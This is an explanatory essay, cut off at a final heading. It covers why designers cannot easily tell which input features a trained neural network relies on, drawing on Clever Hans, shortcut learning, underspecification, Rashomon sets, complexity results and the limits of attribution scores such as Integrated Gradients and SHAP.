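# Which input features a trained model depends on, and why its designers may not know

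## What it means for a trained model to depend on part of its input

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of an X-ray, into an output, such as a verdict on whether the patient has pneumonia. Its designers supply many examples with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match, so nobody writes down the rule it follows. The designers can measure how often the finished model is right, but they cannot learn from this which aspects of the input produce its answers. These could be the lungs, the markings that a hospital prints on its films, or something people have no name for.

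### Clever Hans

The problem of not knowing how a right answer was produced is older than computers. In the early 1900s a horse named Hans performed in Berlin for his owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof and appeared to add, read, tell the date and recognise musical notes. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager, looked for a trick and found none.

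In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported testing the horse Hans while varying one condition at a time. He showed Hans cards with numerals on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 tests when nobody present could see the card. In another experiment, two men each whispered a number into Hans's ear and asked for the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right when neither man knew the other's number, and 29 of 31 when they did. In a third, Hans wore large blinders. He got 6% right when the questioner was out of view and 89% when the questioner was in view. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort could not explain the failures.

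Pfungst eventually saw that Hans was watching the questioner's movements. A questioner would lean forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans would begin to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were moving, and onlookers who did not know what to look for never noticed. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results. This is the best evidence in the book, because Pfungst changed only the cue and Hans's answer changed with it.

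Von Osten, who had trained Hans, believed that the horse could hear questions that a person merely thought, and his own trials seemed to support this. Hans got 95% of the answers wrong in 20 trials with the supposed sound blocked, and none wrong in 28 trials with it let through. But Pfungst repeated the trials and got correct answers with the sound blocked, so von Osten was mistaken about what the horse responded to.

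### The tank detector

Textbooks on neural networks often tell a more modern story. In it, researchers working for the US Army took 100 photographs of tanks hidden among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half of the pictures, and it sorted the other half without error. The Pentagon then tried it on new photographs, where it did no better than chance. Eventually somebody noticed that the photographer had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

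The events in the tank story probably never happened. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected many versions and found that they differ in almost every detail. Depending on the version, what distinguishes the tank photos is cloudy weather, sunny weather, the angle of the shadows or an accident in developing the film. The tanks may be American, Soviet or made of plywood. The story appears almost fully formed in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call it a legend. Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year tells it without calling it one.

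In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall, at Philco-Ford, built a real system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered suggesting at a talk around that time that a network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen guesses that people retelling the story turned Fredkin's suggestion into a finding. Nobody seems to have shown that Fredkin was right, and a preliminary study for the Philco-Ford project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness. Branwen accepts that networks can learn accidental patterns in their data but thinks the legend exaggerates the risk.

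### What designers choose and what they do not

Most of the models discussed here come from supervised learning. The designers collect pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the right answer. They choose an architecture, which is the form of the function f that computes an output from x and a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. They choose a loss, a formula whose value is high when f(x) is far from y. They also choose an optimiser, a procedure that works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. After many such steps the loss is low, and the designers keep the resulting parameters.

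That recipe doesn't specify any features, and the input is only raw numbers. A greyscale image 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high is a list of a million brightness values, and no single value means "lung" or "tank". A feature is any property that one can compute from those numbers, such as the brightness of one pixel, the average brightness of the picture, or whether the picture contains a watermark. Training makes the model depend on some of these properties because using them lowers the loss, but it leaves no record of which ones.

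Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a small example that, unlike the tank story, anyone can rerun. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated the object, which showed that it had learned to use location.

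Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut. It does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails under other conditions, where the intended rule would still work. The word also refers to the feature the rule uses, which predicts the answer in the training data but not where people mean to use the model. So whether a feature is a shortcut depends partly on what people wanted from the model. *Shortcuts* (2020), a plain-language essay in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, points out that location and shape both meet every requirement of the training set-up, so there was no reason to expect the network to rely on shape rather than location.

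The designers' choices do influence which features a model depends on, often unintentionally. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have used the location shortcut. The most common loss for classification tends to make a network stop learning once it has found one simple predictor, and the usual optimisers favour simple functions. These tendencies fall well short of specifying which features a model will depend on.

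### Four claims about a feature

When people say that a model "looks at" a feature, they may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A feature is *informative* if it is statistically associated with the right answer in the data. This is a property of the data and doesn't depend on any model. A feature is *decodable* if one can read it off the model's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small second model trained to predict the feature from the activations. A model *depends on* a feature if changing only that feature can change the output. A feature can also have a high *attribution score*, a number that an attribution method gives to each part of an input and that is supposed to measure how much that part contributed to a particular output.

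Hans's tapping depended on the jerk of the questioner's head, not on the numeral on the card, although the numeral was perfectly informative. The jerk was informative only when the questioner knew the answer.

Decoding a feature from a model's activations does not show that the model's output depends on that feature, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help. A probe nevertheless recovered the tense of other sentences from the models' activations with about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and it did about as well on models whose training data had mixed tenses. Much of the signal came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. So a model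 can carry a feature that its task gave it no reason to use. The experiment does not quite prove that the output does not depend on tense, since the researchers did not test whether changing a sentence's tense changed the output.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did make a change of this sort, inside the network. Their model counts black shapes in an image. It is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and carries a list of numbers for each patch, called a token, through twelve layers, along with a summary token from which the answer comes. Huang and Chang copied tokens from a run on one image into a run on another:

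- In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from an object's token with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing that token left the answer unchanged.
- In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly, yet replacing one object's token could turn an answer of 2 into 1, or 1 into 2.

The model depends on the number of objects, but the copies of the count that are easiest to read in the object tokens no longer affect the answer. A researcher who used only a probe would therefore look in the wrong place. The images are artificial and the model is small, but *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in the language model Qwen3 14B. The broader category a concept belongs to is often readable from the activations, but the directions that encode it only weakly control which word the model predicts.

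### A feature that says nothing and still matters

Dependence can also occur without information. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example with two input numbers, each of which is a feature in its own right. The right answer y is either 1 or −1. The first input is the answer plus some noise s, and the second is the noise alone:

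x1 = y + s
x2 = s

The best model is x1 − x2, which equals y exactly. If y = 1 and the noise s = 3, then x1 = 4 and x2 = 3, and the model outputs 1. If y were −1 with the same noise, x1 would be 2 and x2 would still be 3. Since x2 alone gives no information about y, a model with access only to x2 could do no better than chance. But the best model still depends on x2, because it uses x2 to remove the noise from x1. If x2 rises from 3 to 5 while x1 stays at 4, the output changes from 1 to −1.

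Statisticians call x2 a suppressor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure varies with age. A good model will then use age to correct the blood pressure reading, although age alone does not predict the disease.

Haufe and colleagues think that such cases cast doubt on the notion of a model "using" a feature, and they have a point. Suppose the noise itself changes from 3 to 5. Then x1 becomes 6 and x2 becomes 5, but the output is still 1. Across the data, the output has no association with x2. Whether the model "uses" x2 therefore depends on whether x1 is held fixed. The definition of dependence given above holds it fixed, so the model counts as depending on x2. That definition is a convention, but it is useful because it describes what the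 function does with its inputs, including inputs that never appeared in the training data.

Attribution methods mostly follow the convention. For a weighted sum like this one, the simplest scores are the weights, 1 and −1, so x1 and x2 get scores of equal size. Wilming and colleagues analysed a noisier version of the example and found that most of the popular methods they studied give x2 a nonzero score. This misleads a reader who takes the score to mean that x2 is related to the answer. Haufe and colleagues mention a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using the attribute to predict performance at work, or it may be subtracting the attribute's influence from some other variable, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

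Features can be uninformative individually but decisive together. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) gives an example in which the answer is 1 exactly when two binary signals differ. Each signal alone may have no association with the answer, even though the two together determine it. A search that tests features one at a time would then discard both.

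### Two features that cover for each other

Changing one feature at a time can fail to reveal dependence when either of two features is enough to produce the output. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least one of x1 and x2 is 1, and both are 1. Setting only x1 to 0 leaves the output at 1 because of x2, and setting only x2 to 0 leaves it at 1 because of x1. An experimenter who stopped there would conclude that neither feature matters, although they are the only features the output depends on. Setting both to 0 changes the output to 0. A spam filter that flags any message containing "lottery" or "inheritance" would behave the same way on a message that contains both.

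The model still depends on x1 under this definition, which requires only that changing the feature *can* change the output, and changing x1 does so when x2 starts at 0. If one edit to one input has no effect, the model may still depend on the feature.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same structure inside language models. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, a model should continue with "Mary". Components called name mover heads produce this answer. When researchers disable one of them, a previously idle backup component takes over, so the disabled one looks less important than it was. The backup usually compensates only partly. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, it made up for about 70% of the loss, leaving an effect large enough to see. Hu, Jiang and colleagues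 (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that this self-repair varies in strength between inputs, so the effect of removing a component depends on the rest of the network as well as the component.

A partial remedy is to start with both inputs at 0 and switch on one at a time. If the model computes x1 OR x2, switching on either input turns the output to 1, so the test finds both features. If the model computes x1 AND x2, switching on either input alone does nothing, and the test that works is to start with both at 1 and switch off one at a time. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for idealised circuits. It points out that most existing methods use only the switching-off test, so they find OR structures partially or not at all, and it proposes running both tests and comparing the results.

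An attribution score can miss a dependence in much the same way. Many methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) warns that the gradient can be near zero when the output depends crucially on the input. For example, if a model outputs 2x up to a ceiling of 1, the gradient at x = 1 is zero, yet setting x to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

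### Three ways of not knowing

Designers may have a list of candidate features without knowing which of them the model uses. In the stars and moons example, they can name shape, pixel count and location as candidates, and can distinguish between the rules based on them by testing the model on pictures that vary size or location at random.

Sometimes the right feature is missing from the list of candidates because nobody has thought of it. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. The source is a personal communication from the early 1990s, so the story calls for some of the same caution as the one about the tanks. Smell was a familiar idea to everyone involved.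 Head movements were likewise familiar to von Osten, but he spent his effort trying to show that Hans relied on sound. In such cases one good suggestion is enough, and testing it may be easy.

It is harder when people have no concept for the feature. Geirhos and colleagues mention high-frequency patterns in images, very fine variations from pixel to pixel that are almost invisible to people but that networks can use to classify objects. The philosopher Florian Boge uses the term "what-opacity" for ignorance of what a network has learned from its data, as opposed to how it learns or computes. The term covers all three situations but applies most strongly to this one. To change one feature and leave the rest alone, an experimenter has to be able to say what to change. Asking an expert may not help either. Haufe and colleagues note that a model may exploit complex statistical patterns that nobody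 yet knows about, and that an expert may then reject a correct explanation of the model's output.

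## Why test scores and exhaustive search do not reveal the features

When several features predict the answer equally well in the available data, as shape and location did in the pictures of stars and moons, a test score does not show which of them a model uses. Someone who has the finished model can instead run it on altered inputs, but a photograph can be altered in far too many ways to try them all.

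### Features that agree throughout the data

Suppose every input consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, and the two are equal in every example that anybody has collected. Consider all the models of the form

f(x) = w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2

where w can be any number. Whenever x1 = x2, the output equals x1, whatever w is. All these models therefore have the same loss in training and the same score on any test set in which the two numbers agree. They differ only once the numbers part. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the output is w, so the model with w = 1 outputs 1 and the model with w = 0 outputs 0. Collecting more data from the same source doesn't help, because x1 equals x2 in the new examples too.

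Real features seldom agree perfectly, but when they agree closely, models that use different ones can still get similar test scores. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from genetics. A genetic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Some variants nearly always occur together, so analysts sort them into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. The scores did about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. How well a score did on the first group barely predicted how well it did on the second (rank correlation 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both).

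### Networks that differ only in a random seed

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. With neural networks, the designers get one of these models by chance, because training starts from random parameters and usually goes through the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices.

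D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as much. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on the corrupted ones. The effect depended on the type of corruption, however, and the standard deviation was only 0.3 points when the experimenters changed the brightness.

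Pixelation alters many features at once, so this experiment shows that the copies work differently but not which features they use. An experiment with language models tested a single feature, gender. The models rated how similar two sentences are, and the experimenters compared "a doctor is walking" first with "a woman is walking" and then with "a man is walking". They repeated this for many professions and measured how closely the gap between the two ratings followed the real share of women in each profession. Across 100 models that differed only in their seeds, this correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Yet on the ordinary test, all the models' ratings had correlations with human ratings between 0.87 and 0.90. Since the experimenters changed only the gendered word, this is good evidence that the models depend on gender to different degrees.

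The same paper examines 15 networks that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. Staff order extra blood tests for patients they are watching closely, so the timing and choice of tests reflect hospital routine as well as the patient's body. When the experimenters shifted the recorded times and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell by different amounts in different networks. Even between two networks that differed only in their random seeds, most of the decisions that flipped were for different patients or different times. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time did just as well on the ordinary test data, so the task had not required that feature.

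In these cases, the seed determines whether a model uses the wrong feature, and a model without this fault scores equally well. This differs from the usual account of shortcuts, in which using the wrong feature raises the score, so every well-trained model would have the same fault. Here the designers could in principle require a model without the fault and lose no accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding such requirements to training, but designers can only exclude a feature they have thought of.

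Scale may reduce the arbitrariness. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word probabilities of language models trained from different seeds. The models diverged partway through training, and only the larger ones later converged again. They agreed more on common words than on rare ones. This is somewhat reassuring about large models, but similar outputs on ordinary text don't establish that models use similar features, as the example with x1 and x2 shows. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image classifier, pretrained on many more pictures. Its accuracy under a change of contrast still varied about 20 times as much between seeds as its ordinary accuracy did.

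The problem persists in practice. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model outperforms another. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting parameters, only the order of the data, or only dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). They found that two networks that gave the same answer to the same input could have their highest attribution scores on different parts of it. On tabular data, varying the starting parameters generally produced the least overlap between the highest-scoring parts. Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap is not conclusive evidence of different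 mechanisms, so their result is weaker than the one about gendered words.

### How far importance varies among good models

Statisticians call the existence of many good but different models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn it into something one can measure. They define a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

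reliance = (average loss after scrambling the feature) / (average loss before)

Scrambling a feature means giving each case that feature's value from another case chosen at random. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling does not change the loss, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubles the loss.

Reliance on x1 can vary widely among equally accurate models, such as those of the form w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2. Suppose the right answer is x1 plus some noise, x1 and the noise each have variance 1, and the loss is squared error. When x1 = x2, every model has an average loss of 1, which comes entirely from the noise. Scrambling x1 replaces it with an independent value. The difference between the old and new values has variance 2, and the model multiplies that difference by w, so the average loss becomes 1 + 2w². Reliance on x1 is therefore 1 when w = 0, 1.5 when w = 1/2, and 3 when w = 1.

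Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models in a chosen class whose loss is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the program, so they fitted their own models to predict its scores for violent reoffending, using data on 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They set the margin at about 10% of the reference model's loss.

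| Features scrambled together | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 1.77 | 3.61 |

A model can imitate COMPAS well without using race or sex at all, but so can a model whose loss rises by 56% when race and sex are scrambled. Every good imitation in the class, however, relies on age, prior offences or the type of charge. Applying these ranges to COMPAS itself requires assuming that the class contains a good model that relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. Even if COMPAS relied little on race, it could still be unfair, because police arrest some groups disproportionately and a criminal record can then partly stand in for race.

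Analysts who report only their best model can easily mislead themselves. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the feature ranking from the single best decision tree, a flowchart of simple questions, with the ranking from at least 10,000 trees that are nearly as good. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, agreement was 0.71 for a diabetes dataset but −0.22 for a banking one. Using the best 100 trees raised the banking figure to 0.64, so a modest sample can be much better than a single model. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes how equally accurate models in genetics single out different genes. For one common type of linear model, the genes change systematically with a setting that the analyst controls, so the choice of which settings to try influences which genes appear in the results.

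Correlated features widen these ranges. Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional measure that scrambles x1 only among cases with the same x2. In the example above, cases with the same x2 also have the same x1, so scrambling changes nothing and the conditional reliance is 1 for every w, even w = 1, where the model uses only x1. The conditional measure shows whether a model uses information that only x1 supplies, not whether its output depends on x1.

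A range is still useful if its lower end is well above 1, because then every good model in the class relies on the feature, and nobody needs to inspect the models individually. But the range is hard to compute. Fisher and colleagues could do so for linear models and some more flexible ones, but left neural networks as an open problem. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists the kinds of model for which researchers can now compute or approximate the set of good models. The list includes decision trees, simple risk scores and one specialised type of neural network, but not neural networks in general.

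### Too many subsets to try

In principle, a designer could find out which parts of the input one finished model uses by testing the effect of changing every possible subset of the input values. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common size for image classifiers, has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Testing them one at a time is easy but misses values that matter only in combination. There are about 11 billion pairs, and the total number of subsets, 2^150,528, has more than 45,000 digits.

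There may be a cleverer method than trying every subset, but finding out requires an exact statement of the problem. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) gives one for functions whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. Given a function Φ, a particular input x, a size k and a probability δ, the relevant-input problem is to decide whether there is a set S of at most k input values such that, if one holds the values in S fixed and draws all the others at random, the output stays the same with probability at least δ.

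Their paper illustrates such a function with

Φ = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3)

The output is 1 for the input (1, 1, 1). Of the other seven possible inputs, only the four with x3 = 0 give 1, so with nothing fixed the output is 1 in 5/8 of cases. If x1 is fixed at 1, four inputs remain, and three of them give 1. The same counting produces the rest of the table.

| Values held at 1 | Probability that the output is still 1 |
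|---|---|
| None | 5/8 |
| x1 | 3/4 |
| x2 | 3/4 |
| x3 | 1/4 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 |
| x1 and x3 | 1/2 |
| x2 and x3 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 |

The smallest set depends on δ. It is x1 with x2 for δ = 0.9, either x1 or x2 alone for δ = 0.7, and the empty set for δ = 0.6. Fixing more values can also lower the probability, as when adding x3 to x1 reduces it from 3/4 to 1/2. A search therefore does not always get closer to the answer when it adds a value.

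### What the hardness results show

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for any δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, the relevant-input problem is complete for a class called NP^PP, which combines two kinds of difficulty. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which one can check a proposed solution quickly, though finding one may take very long. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In a PP problem, one must decide whether more than half of an enormous collection of cases have some property. The relevant-input problem involves both, since one must find the right set among exponentially many, and checking each set means counting over all the ways of filling in the other values. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for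 every other problem in NP^PP. Computer scientists generally believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

The counting is easier to get around. Running the model on 10,000 random fillings estimates the probability to within about one percentage point, which is good enough unless the true value is very close to δ. Wäldchen and colleagues allow for this by requiring an answer only when the probability is at least δ or clearly below it. Choosing the set remains hard even with this allowance. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves a similar result for neural networks with continuous inputs. If the other values are fixed, for example at zero, one run of the network is enough to check a set, but finding the smallest set is still as hard as any problem in NP.

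*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) shows that accepting a set somewhat larger than the smallest doesn't make the search much easier in general. If the input has d values and the smallest suitable set has k of them, a method has approximation factor c if it always returns a suitable set of at most c times k values. Returning all d values achieves a factor of d without any search. For any α between 0 and 1, no method that runs in polynomial time can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. With d = 150,528 and α = 0.1, that factor is about 45,700, though this is only an illustration, because the theorem concerns how difficulty grows with d, not one size of image.

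The proof starts from a standard hard problem, which is to decide whether any setting of a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Macdonald and colleagues build a larger function around the formula. If some setting makes the formula true, this function has a small relevant set. Otherwise, every relevant set is very large. A method with a good enough approximation factor could distinguish the two cases and so solve the original problem. However, Wäldchen and colleagues note that Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs, can be approximated efficiently in some cases.

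### Are these only worst cases?

These theorems rule out a fast method that works for *every* function. The functions in the proofs contain logical puzzles, and a network trained on X-rays may be far more orderly. Macdonald and colleagues treat the result as a reason to use methods without guarantees. Their method gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1 and adjusts the scores to keep the output steady while using as few pixels as possible. On two image datasets it did better than established methods, particularly at finding small sets of pixels, though nobody can tell how far those sets were from the smallest.

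Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, instead study sets of features whose values guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. They don't require the smallest such set, only one from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee. This makes the search much shorter. One starts with all the features and tries to drop each in turn, keeping it only if the guarantee would otherwise fail. For Φ at (1, 1, 1), one can drop x3 but then neither x1 nor x2, which leaves the set {x1, x2}. This works because adding features to a set never destroys a guarantee, although it can lower a probability, as the table showed.

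Huang and colleagues call a feature necessary if it belongs to every such set, relevant if it belongs to at least one, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, and ignores x4. At (1, 1, 1, 1), any two of the first three features guarantee the output, so all three are relevant, none is necessary, and x4 is irrelevant. These labels apply to one input at a time, so a feature the model depends on can still be irrelevant at some inputs. For Φ, x3 is irrelevant at (1, 1, 1), but at (0, 0, 1) changing x3 to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1.

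How practical this is depends on the model. For decision trees, one can quickly decide whether a feature is necessary or relevant. For a neural network, even checking one set of features is hard, because one must show that no combination of values for the other features changes the output. Bassan and colleagues note that researchers have mostly applied such methods to simpler models or small networks.

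They propose training the network to output the set along with its answer. For each input value, the network also produces a number that indicates whether to keep it. During training, the network runs a second time with the kept values in place and the others altered. The loss penalises wrong answers, changes in the answer on the second run, and large sets. On photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, the sets contained on average 0.46% of the input and passed the sufficiency test for 81% of images. The network produced them in a fraction of a millisecond, while a search method called SIS took over four minutes per image. Accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points. On handwritten digits, the sets contained on average 1.42% of the input and passed for 99% of images, with no loss of accuracy.

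These figures depend on how the experimenters change the rest of the image. In the tests just described, an attack procedure made limited changes to the other pixels. The sets that SIS found for an ordinary digit classifier passed this kind of test 98% of the time, but only 46% of the time when the experimenters set the other pixels to zero. Such half-blank images are unlike the classifier's training images, so its output on them may reveal little about how it treats ordinary ones. Training a new network on altered images reduces this problem for that network. But designers learn little from it about a model already in use, since the two networks may do the same task with different features.

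### From a set of pixels to a feature

Suppose a search did find the smallest set of pixels sufficient for the network's verdict on an X-ray, and all of them lay on a marker that the hospital prints on its films. This would be a useful hint, but the designers still wouldn't know whether the network responded to the marker's letters, their brightness or a sharp edge. The marker might also be somewhere else on the next film, and then the set would contain different pixels.

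An input has far more computable features than subsets of its values. Three values that are each 0 or 1 have 8 subsets but 256 possible yes-or-no features, because each of the 8 combinations of 0s and 1s can be assigned yes or no. For d such values, there are 2^(2^d) yes-or-no features.

Some simple properties are also spread across so many input features that no small set of features reveals them. Suppose a model receives a picture of 150,528 pixels, each black or white, and outputs 1 when more than half are white. For an all-white picture, any 75,265 pixels guarantee the output, and no smaller set does. There are more than 2^150,000 such sets. By the definitions of Huang and colleagues, every pixel is relevant and none is necessary. A person would describe the rule as "mostly white", but could not work that out from any one of the sets.

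## What attribution scores can and cannot prove

Searching for the smallest set of pixels that decides an output is too slow for most networks, so people usually use attribution methods, which are much faster. With some of the most popular methods, users cannot in general infer from a score of zero that the model ignores that part of the input, or from a positive score that raising its value would raise the output, though they often do. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from scores close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the study's measure of patients' survival.

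### Three ways to compute a score

The simplest score is the gradient. For a model f and an input x, the score of feature x_j is

∂f/∂x_j

or the rate at which the output changes with x_j alone. This describes only the immediate surroundings of x, so it misses the dependence in the earlier example, where a model outputs 2x up to a ceiling of 1 and x = 1.

Integrated Gradients deals with such cases by comparing the input with a baseline b, a reference input such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line from b to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that x_j has travelled:

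score of x_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα

In the example with the ceiling, take b = 0 and x = 1. The gradient is 2 for the first half of the path from b to x and 0 for the second half, so the average gradient and the score are both 1.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced these in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a game among players who cooperate. In SHAP the players are features. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from x and the others take values drawn from the data. One can then fix the features one at a time, in some order, and record how much v changes when x_j's turn comes. The score of x_j is the average change over all possible orders:

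score of x_j = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum covers every set S that does not contain x_j. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before x_j.

The function Φ = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3) is a convenient example because the earlier table of probabilities for the input (1, 1, 1) already contains every v(S). The three features have six possible orders, and x3 can come first, second or third.

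| When x3 is fixed | Number of orders | Average output before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5/8, then 1/4 | −3/8 |
| After x1 only | 1 | 3/4, then 1/2 | −1/4 |
| After x2 only | 1 | 3/4, then 1/2 | −1/4 |
| Last | 2 | 1, then 1 | 0 |

The score of x3 is the average of the six changes, −5/24. The same calculation gives x1 and x2 scores of 7/24 each. With many features there are too many sets to go through, so the SHAP software estimates the scores from a sample.

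### Completeness and linearity

Integrated Gradients and SHAP seem trustworthy partly because they are complete, which means that the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output at x and its average output over the baseline. The baseline is usually a single input for Integrated Gradients and the training data for SHAP. In the example with Φ, the scores add up to 9/24, or 3/8, which is the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 5/8.

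SHAP scores are linear, which means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that in a weighted sum, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. A feature with weight 2 whose value is 5 above its mean scores 10.

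When a model has only one feature, completeness fixes that feature's score at f(x) − f(b). The three models in the table, all with baseline b = 0 and input x = 1, show how little one can infer from this score about the effect of changing x.

| Model | Score | Slope at x = 1 | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| x² − x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 3x − 2x² | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.88 |

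The second model has a score of 0, but raising x slightly above 1 raises its output. Its slope is 2x − 1, which goes from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the average slope is 0. The third model has a score of 1, but raising x slightly above 1 lowers its output. Its slope is 3 − 4x, which falls from 3 at the baseline to −1 at the input. These scores correctly compare the output at 1 with the output at 0, but they don't predict what a small change at 1 would do.

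Such models don't have to be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn from a normal distribution. Under a condition on the baseline, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign for more than a quarter but fewer than half of these models.

### The impossibility theorem

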